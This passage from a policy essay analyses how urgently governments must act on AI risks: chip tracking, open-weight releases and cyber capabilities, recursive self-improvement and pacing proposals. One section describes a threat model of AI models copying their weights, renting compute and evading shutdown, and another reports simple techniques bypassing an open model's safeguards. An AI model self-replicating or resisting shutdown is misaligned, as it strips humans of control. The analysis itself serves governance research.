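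Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei also suggest that the controls have lost at most a modest part of their useful life so far. If they remain effective until 2028 or beyond, they will last far longer than a lockdown that must end after 20 days. However, the forecast for 2028 assumes that China cannot get foreign memory, so a breakthrough in Chinese memory production would considerably strengthen the critics' case.

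### Tracking chips while they are in few places

A government can start restricting new chips at any time, as long as their production remains concentrated. If it waits, the restrictions won't cover chips sold in the meantime, but they will work just as well on later ones. Keeping track of existing chips, however, is much easier while most of them are in large data centres with known owners, because chips are hard to find again once they are scattered.

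Barnett thinks the spread of AI hardware could become effectively irreversible. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, and governments that expect a future ban might stockpile chips in secret. Even a country that declared all its chips honestly would have to convince its rivals that it had no others, including in military data centres.

For now, ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the computing power outside those five companies still rose at least fourfold, because the total grew quickly. A regime meant to prevent secret training has to deal with all of that outside computing power, even if its share of the total is falling.

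Chips can become hard to trace soon after they are sold. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 or proved that they went to China. Within China, many dealers handle small lots. One told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. To find those chips, inspectors would have to search many ordinary server rooms instead of a few huge buildings.

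US policy has begun to cover chips that are already installed. In May, BIS (2026) assured legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already held. Morrison Foerster explain that the stricter November rule also applies when a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

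That threat works only on companies that want more chips. With the world's stock growing 2.6-fold a year, a data centre without new supplies would quickly fall behind, so most legitimate operators have good reason to comply. Smugglers and the buyers of smuggled chips have already lost legal access, so they have little more to lose. The rule's limit of about 760 H100s is also fixed, so, like compute thresholds, it will become less effective as better methods let developers do more with the same number of chips.

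A government that wants to track chips could start by recording where each new one goes when it leaves the factory. If it started at the end of 2026, and the world's AI computing power kept growing at the same rate, the register would cover about 62% of that power after one year and 85% after two. The remaining 15% would still be more than 50 million H100-equivalents. Most of these chips are probably in the data centres of large companies, where inspectors could record them now. If the owners resell them as newer chips arrive, each sale will make them harder to record.

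## Published model weights: a step that cannot be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file and remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are physical and limited in number, so inspectors who start late can still find some of them. A rule on release that arrives after a model's weights are published is too late for that model, but it keeps its full value for every model still unpublished.

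### What a late rule misses

A release rule might require tests before publication or forbid publishing models with certain dangerous abilities. If the rule starts late, models published in the meantime stay available. The most capable of them matters most, because people who want to misuse a free model can choose the best one. The damage from a delay therefore depends on whether a major release happens before the rule starts.

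For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later it was still the leading open-weight model (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A worldwide rule could have stopped the release if it had started on 3 November, but 5 November would have been too late. Waiting from then until the end of the month would have done little further harm, because no better open model came out in that time.

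A national rule would achieve much less. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a ban that covered only American developers would leave the best free model available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington considered a ban during the summer and decided against it. A release rule also depends on security, because someone who steals unpublished weights can spread them just as widely.

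Stopping publication also has drawbacks, because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to special tasks and study its safety. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and a model that diagnoses disease in cassava plants on a phone without a signal.

### The gap between closed and open models

New abilities usually appear first in closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. Open-weight models reach the same level some months later. Researchers measure the gap by counting back from an open model's release to the release of the first closed model that scored as high.

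By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, but only because 29 more days had passed. The gap at publication is the better guide to how long a dangerous ability stays in closed models.

Mozilla has collected several other estimates. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, repeated the comparison on 18 benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, give figures for cyberattack skills.

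| Ability measured | Source | Gap | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, five major releases | Raschka | 64 to 175 days at publication | No steady trend |
| General | Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | About 4 months on average | |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla | 4.4 months | Open models improving faster |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | Dborin | Just under 5 months | Flat |
| Cyberattack skills | AISI | 4 to 7 months | Down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
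| Cyberattack skills | Barry | 6 to 7 months | |

Barry's figure is for October, about two months after the leading open model on that index came out, so the gap at the model's release was closer to AISI's range. AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July.

It is risky to assume that the gap between open and closed models will keep shrinking at the same rate. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But in June 2026 Dborin fitted a similar line to a popular index of general ability, which put the gap at zero on 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka found a gap of 93 days, using a different index from the same firm. Dborin had warned that the line relied on a single index.

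### What the window allows

If the cyber gap holds, governments and software makers will have four to seven months after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model to notice it and respond before it appears in a model that anyone can download. Companies can fix many known weaknesses in a few months, but a legislature that starts drafting a release rule when the danger appears will probably finish too late, so the rule would have to be in force already.

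Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such window. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skills, though it scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

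Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but a US government testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The centre published its assessment on 17 September, after the weights were already public. The results could still warn defenders, but they came too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

The window may be longer than public scores suggest, because companies can develop an ability privately before they release a model that has it. If they told governments at that point, defenders could start sooner. But the window can be shorter. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that users can make a model more capable after its release by adding tools or specialised data, or by letting it compute for longer. In one example, an open model with four billion parameters matched o3-mini, a larger closed model, because researchers found a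 better way to use extra computation. A published model can therefore become more dangerous without any change to its weights, and tests before release may underestimate the danger.

The time before open models catch up with the latest closed ones is already running. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two closed OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest test. GPT-6 Astra was available by October, so if open models stay within seven months of closed ones in cyber capability, one should be able to do the same by about May 2027.

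### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers had taken software that security teams use to test their own defences and combined it with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software lets AI agents search all of a victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of systems.

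The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost than before. It said ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because they generated so much activity, though *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that future tools may be stealthier.

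Evidence of the attacks arrived late. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials were still saying that experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of weaknesses found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. The general danger was foreseeable, however. In an earlier forecast of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027, the NCSC had judged that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

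The rise began soon after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, but that does not show that GLM-5.3 caused it. According to Johnson, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that older open models, such as DeepSeek's, worked well enough for many attackers and had safeguards that were easy to overcome. A release rule introduced in the summer of 2026 would not have affected those models or stopped the illegal resale of access to closed models.

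Some commentators doubt that open models have done as much harm as people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out. Critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks then surged in October. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his view that open models speed up a problem rather than create a new kind of disaster, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

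His comparison also leaves out that between April and August, defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of weaknesses before a comparable free model existed. GLM-5.3's effects may have been mild partly because defenders had those months to prepare. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had the same tool from the start.

The NCSC's finding about ordinary security means that defenders can still do a great deal after a model's release. An organisation that fixes a weakness in its systems protects itself from every model that relies on that weakness, including models already published. It has until an attacker finds the weakness, which is likely to happen sooner as attacks become cheaper. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that open models make it more urgent to deliver published fixes to users.

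The reassurance may not last, though. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, warned that continuing progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. AISI published its results on the better-defended network the same day.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists publishing model weights as one of fifteen ways of losing control over AI. The system of control he has in mind would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would weaken the threshold. Countries would check one another's compliance.

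Barnett sorts the developments into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer computation when a model runs | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
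| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can operate on their own | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

A reversible problem can still have permanent results. Barnett also maps which developments cause others, and eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model being developed. Two of those eight, cheating on monitoring and refusal of inspection, are in the reversible column. A country that refuses inspection for two years can later allow it, but if it trained a dangerous model in the meantime, it cannot undo that. Governments should therefore judge a problem's urgency by what it can lead to as well as by whether they could reverse it.

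Barnett places the irreversible step before publication, when a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model. He includes any model that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help develop another that could, or do either after modification. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors therefore have to look for small clusters as well as large ones.

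Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because other countries could not verify that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even if secure logs recorded every authorised copy, someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer has the best opportunity to make such a copy, and may also want to keep one.

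That makes a ban on training such models more valuable than a ban on releasing them, but much harder to enforce. A release ban is still useful after training, because a government has only one organisation to watch as long as only the developer has the weights. Once the weights are public, it would have to watch everyone with a few suitable chips.

### Does an invisible limit justify acting early?

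Barnett advises governments to act before they have clear signals, because a point of no return is hard to see before they pass it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows a model's abilities before its developer trains it.

A simple calculation can test this inference. Let h be the chance of passing the point of no return in the next month, L the loss if that happens, and c the cost of having a measure in force for a month. Suppose the measure removes the danger completely. Starting it a month sooner then prevents an average loss of h·L and costs c, so it is worthwhile if

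h > c/L

Barnett is right that governments cannot save money by waiting until just before the point is reached, because they cannot see it coming. But h could still be small even if governments do not know where the point lies. The argument also fails if the point has already passed, because the measure would then have nothing to protect.

The strength of the argument depends mainly on the measure's cost. A measure that costs a thousandth of the possible loss each month is worth starting if the monthly risk is above 0.1%, while one that costs a twentieth is worth starting only if the risk is above 5%. Barnett recommends measures he considers relatively cheap: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring AI companies to report what their models can do, and improving diplomacy between the US and China. He does not propose stopping AI development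 now. His reasoning supports these cheap measures well, but a ban on all open-weight releases would need separate evidence that the monthly risk is high enough to justify its cost.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if it brings better information or makes the measure less burdensome. Otherwise, a month's delay uses up time and leaves the calculation unchanged. The reaction to Mythos Preview shows how waiting can bring information. In April some commentators expected disaster if criminals obtained such a model. By the end of October a comparable model had been free for about two months, and Lambert could point to heavy strain on security teams but not to a general breakdown. This should lower estimates of the danger from models at that level, but it is weaker evidence about models that can break into well-defended networks.

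### Software that spreads by itself

In the autumn attacks, attackers chose targets and set AI agents to work, so the number of attacks depended on how many people launched them. A computer worm spreads without a person launching each attack. It breaks into a computer, copies itself there and uses that computer to infect others. As in an epidemic, more infected machines lead to more new infections.

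Suppose a worm can infect one million computers, starts on one of them and doubles every 30 minutes. It reaches 1% of the computers (10,000) in under seven hours and half of the million in about ten. While the worm is still rare, an hour's delay in blocking it roughly quadruples the number of infected machines. England's Covid-19 epidemic took about six days to quadruple in March 2020. If the worm doubled every ten seconds, it would reach the first 10,000 machines in a little over two minutes. People could not meet and decide on a response in that time, so the defence would have to be automatic and already installed.

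Repairing vulnerable computers in advance works like vaccination. If the worm picks its targets at random and half of the computers are already safe, each infected machine finds new victims half as fast. The doubling time rises from 30 minutes to an hour, and reaching 10,000 machines takes over 13 hours. The repaired half also stays protected permanently. Even a brief block on the worm's traffic can help if technicians repair machines while it lasts. Without those repairs, the block would be like a short lockdown that ends with nearly everyone still susceptible.

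AI systems might one day spread in a similar way. Barnett describes models that could obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Some might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm, but he thinks a catastrophically dangerous one could be extremely hard to stop. He cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

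Models are getting better at the skills this would require. The two OpenAI models that AISI tested broke into a defended network without human help, although the network was simulated and their safeguards were off. They would also need to copy themselves, find hardware and avoid detection, which the test did not measure.

A self-copying model of today's size would probably spread more slowly than a worm. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and running the model requires several powerful chips, which most home and office computers lack. But a worm depends on particular weaknesses, while a capable model could look for new ones or pay for computing power.

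The reproduction number would be the average number of new copies each copy started before someone shut it down. If it were above 1, the number of copies to find would keep doubling. Barnett doesn't estimate how fast this would happen, so it is unknown how much harm a delay of an hour or a week would do. Some defences could lower the reproduction number before any outbreak. Goemans and colleagues include controls on cloud computing among their proposals for governing AI, and cloud companies that checked their customers could make it harder for a model to rent the hardware for its next copy.

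## Automated AI research: whether AI progress feeds on itself

A model that copied itself would multiply because each copy could start others. AI research may feed on itself in a similar way, since better AI systems can speed up the work that produces still better ones. This process is called automated AI research or recursive self-improvement. It is more likely to compound like an epidemic than anything else AI governance tries to control, and it might grow even faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI. Researchers disagree about whether that speed-up will lead to further ones.

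### Growth from inside and from outside

Cases of a disease can rise in a town because residents infect one another or because travellers keep bringing it in. If the number of infected travellers doubles every month, cases will double too, even if each infected resident infects fewer than one other person on average. Closing the town to travellers would show which was causing the rise.

Companies hire more researchers and buy more chips each year, so models would improve even if AI did none of the research. The test of whether AI progress feeds on itself is whether progress in software (the methods and data used to build models) would speed up or slow down if AI did the research and computing power stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of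 finding improvements, in which case progress would accelerate without extra hardware.

### The feedback model

Let S be the level of software, scaled so that doubling S is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Let r be the number of times S doubles when the total research done so far doubles. (This r is unrelated to the growth rate r of an epidemic.) Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and r measures how quickly this happens. If r is 2, each doubling of S requires 1.4 times as much total research as the one before. If r is 1, it requires twice as much, and if r is 0.5, it requires four times as much.

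Write C for the total research done so far. The definition of r means that S is proportional to C^r, so C is proportional to S^(1/r), and S grows r times as fast as C in percentage terms. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then doubling S doubles the research done each month. C therefore grows at a rate proportional to S/C, which gives

growth rate of S = k·S^(1−1/r)

where k is a constant.

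If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls as software improves. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, so S grows exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises. The reproduction number of an epidemic also has a threshold of 1, but infections fall when it is below 1, while an r below 1 only slows progress.

Suppose r is 2. The growth rate is then proportional to the square root of S, so every doubling of S raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.41, and the next doubling takes 0.71 of the time. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.2, the third 3.0 and the fourth 2.1. The sum of this endless series is

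6/(1 − 0.71) ≈ 20 months

In the equation, S becomes infinite at that point. No real quantity can become infinite, so within about 20 months growth would run into some limit the equation leaves out.

One such limit is the time it takes to get from a better model to better research to the next model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time, which is much like the generation interval of a disease, and argues that earlier work neglected it. The paper also finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than models borrowed from economics suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity. If software in the example could double at most once a month, growth would never reach infinity, but the window would hardly lengthen, because a thousandfold improvement would take about 22 months instead of 20.

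Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added other limits to the model, including the distance to the best software physically possible and the diminishing returns from putting more AI researchers to work in parallel. They guessed that software feedback had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

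### What METR found at Anthropic

The model describes AI that does all the research. METR examined how far Anthropic had moved in that direction. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

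The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR estimates a factor of about two, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

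METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. These figures cover well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was less sure about "messy" work. AI also could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

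Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on both. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

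### A warning threshold that came late

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company imposes on itself, includes a threshold for this danger. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

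*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up there was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

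If METR is right, the public learned of the crossing nearly four months late. Faster research would keep building on itself during such a delay, just as a fast-growing epidemic keeps spreading while reports of it are delayed. Anthropic said in an early November filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, because their work is only one of several inputs to progress.

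Some progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, so any speedup has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply 60% of progress, they now have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

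Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. A single increase in labour speeds up progress only temporarily, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Sustaining a doubled pace for months therefore requires the speed-up from AI to keep rising. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. A tenfold speed-up is like a researcher getting ten days of work done in each calendar day, which is worth more than a team of ten who have to coordinate.

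The forecast depends on whether further gains in AI speed up researchers even more. If they do, each improvement will shorten the wait for the next. Cotra considers this a reasonable default expectation, and says that the simplest extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, within a year. If the speed-up stays at tenfold, progress will fall back towards its old pace. METR's figure of 1.9 compares one average slope with another, so it isn't enough to determine which of these is happening.

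There is some evidence against a one-time jump in AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that a single leap with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise unchanged progress, could account for the results of the public models alone. That explanation no longer fit once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Faster coding and slower progress

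Earlier measurements suggested a much smaller effect. In a METR trial from the first half of 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools than without. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a follow-up trial could not produce a reliable estimate. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. Some of the others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

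Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if the quality of each line had not changed, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

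In April, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI 1.6-fold but total AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. Cotra's reasoning, applied in reverse, gives almost the same result. The square root of 1.6 is 1.26, so if algorithms supply 60 to 80% of progress, total progress speeds up 1.16- to 1.21-fold. The two estimates therefore agree on how faster labour translates into faster progress, but differ on how much AI speeds up labour (1.6-fold in April and about tenfold in November).

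If both figures are right, the speed-up grew sixfold in seven months, which would be strong evidence of compounding. But they come from different methods, and either could be wrong. The twelvefold figure that supports Cotra's estimate comes from employees judging their own work. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold, and METR doubted even those answers. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey of this kind.

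METR's new estimate avoids part of the problem because it starts from the models' scores rather than employees' beliefs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's numbers to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This surprised them, because three months earlier the most aggressive forecast from their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

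One of their projections assumes that progress keeps its recent pace without accelerating further, and it still reaches such an AI by the end of 2027. Another extends the speed-up that staff report along an exponential curve and reaches one in mid-2028. Full automation could therefore come soon even if the feedback turns out to be weak. The strength of the feedback matters more for what happens afterwards.

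### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the feedback model, doubling S doubled research. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, doubling S multiplies research by only 1.41. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(½−1/r), and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. An r of exactly 2, which led to runaway growth in 20 months in the feedback model, gives steady exponential growth here. The threshold falls back towards 1 if better algorithms also make each experiment need less computing power, but it falls only slightly if new ideas have to be tested at full scale.

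Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI has contributed less to that acceleration than METR thinks. METR ruled out growth in training compute as an explanation, but companies also use chips for research. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would raise it by only 46%. After accounting for research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

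Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company increased its research compute in step with the gain from AI. If so, part of the apparent feedback comes from added chips, and acceleration will weaken when chips run short. He concludes that regulators should give more attention to limits on research compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers each stage of the loop separately. Better models produced much more research labour than he had expected. The extra labour seems to have produced progress without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless unless compute also grows faster. This evidence does not test a milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but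 was not confident, and Anthropic removed the details. Davidson is now more inclined to expect accelerating progress, but thinks it "could still go either way".

### Gains that appear only at scale

A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a bias in this method that arises because some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a design that activates only part of a model at a time saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If a company keeps enlarging its training runs, its measured efficiency gains include a benefit from scale that would be missing if compute stayed fixed.

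Another of his invented examples shows the size of the bias. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, however, the new algorithms perform as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, so they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

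Davidson considers the effect small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time. But in his example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.3, which means acceleration, to about 1. The bias could therefore change the conclusion if r is close to the threshold, though it would hardly matter if r were 3.

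### Chips, power and factories

Computing power grows quickly but doesn't feed on itself to the same degree. The world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate it grows by about 8% for each month that limits are delayed. That growth comes mainly from companies spending more, and spending cannot keep multiplying for long. *My picture of the present in AI* put planned investment for 2026 at around $650 billion, or 2% of US output. If that investment doubled every year, it would exceed 60% of today's US output within five years. Data centres also need power stations and chip factories, which take years to build however good the software is.

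AI could eventually speed up hardware production as well as software research. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots also build the factories. The hardware loops would probably start more slowly but could continue after software had reached its limits. The paper estimates that effective computing power could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Those limits are too distant to protect anyone in the next few years. Shortages of chips and electricity are much closer, and they slow the software loop mainly by limiting experiments.

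### How r sets the length of the window

Suppose a measure has to take effect before software improves by a fixed amount, counted from the day AI takes over all the research. The table assumes that running experiments doesn't slow the research and that software takes six months to double for the first time. Six months is between the doubling times implied by threefold and sixfold yearly gains in algorithms.

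| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Window for a 32-fold limit | Window for a 1,000-fold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 15 years | over 500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 44 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 15 months | 16 months |

When r is well below 1, a government that can tolerate more capable AI has far longer to act. When r is 2, tolerating a 1,000-fold improvement instead of a 32-fold one gives it only three more months. Delays also do much more damage when they come late. With an r of 2, S grows by 11% in the first month, 50% in the sixteenth, and more than ninefold in the twentieth, compared with 12% every month when r is 1.

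A measure that only slows research, such as a compulsory wait between model generations, loses value more evenly. Halving the pace doubles the time left before any given limit, so the measure gains as many months as remain when it starts, and each month of delay reduces that gain by one month. If the limit is 1,000-fold, starting ten months late loses a sixth of the gain when r is 1 and half when r is 2.

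These windows start at full automation, which has not happened yet, so the time until then must be added to them. *My picture of the present in AI* and METR's assessment also show that even the present speed-up is hard to measure. Small errors matter because slight differences in acceleration can move the date of an event dramatically, as Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He advises planning both for a decisive 2027 and for a longer wait.

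Early progress would be weak evidence about r. Software would take 13.1 months to double twice if r is 0.8 and 11.3 months if it is 1.2, a smaller difference than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the current pace. If r is 2, half of the 20 months will have passed by the time software has doubled twice. Companies could provide better evidence sooner by testing each year's algorithms at the previous year's scale, as Davidson proposes, and publishing the results.

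## Waiting periods and compute caps between model generations

If better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a company can slow the process by waiting before it uses each new model for that research, or by using less computing power for the research. Both are forms of pacing, which means deliberately setting how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it. A fixed wait slows research more as the time between model generations gets shorter, while most other limits become weaker.

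### How pacing became a proposal

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested how the US could begin alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed four options:

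- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies publish (perhaps 25%), which would leave at most 5% for everything else
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
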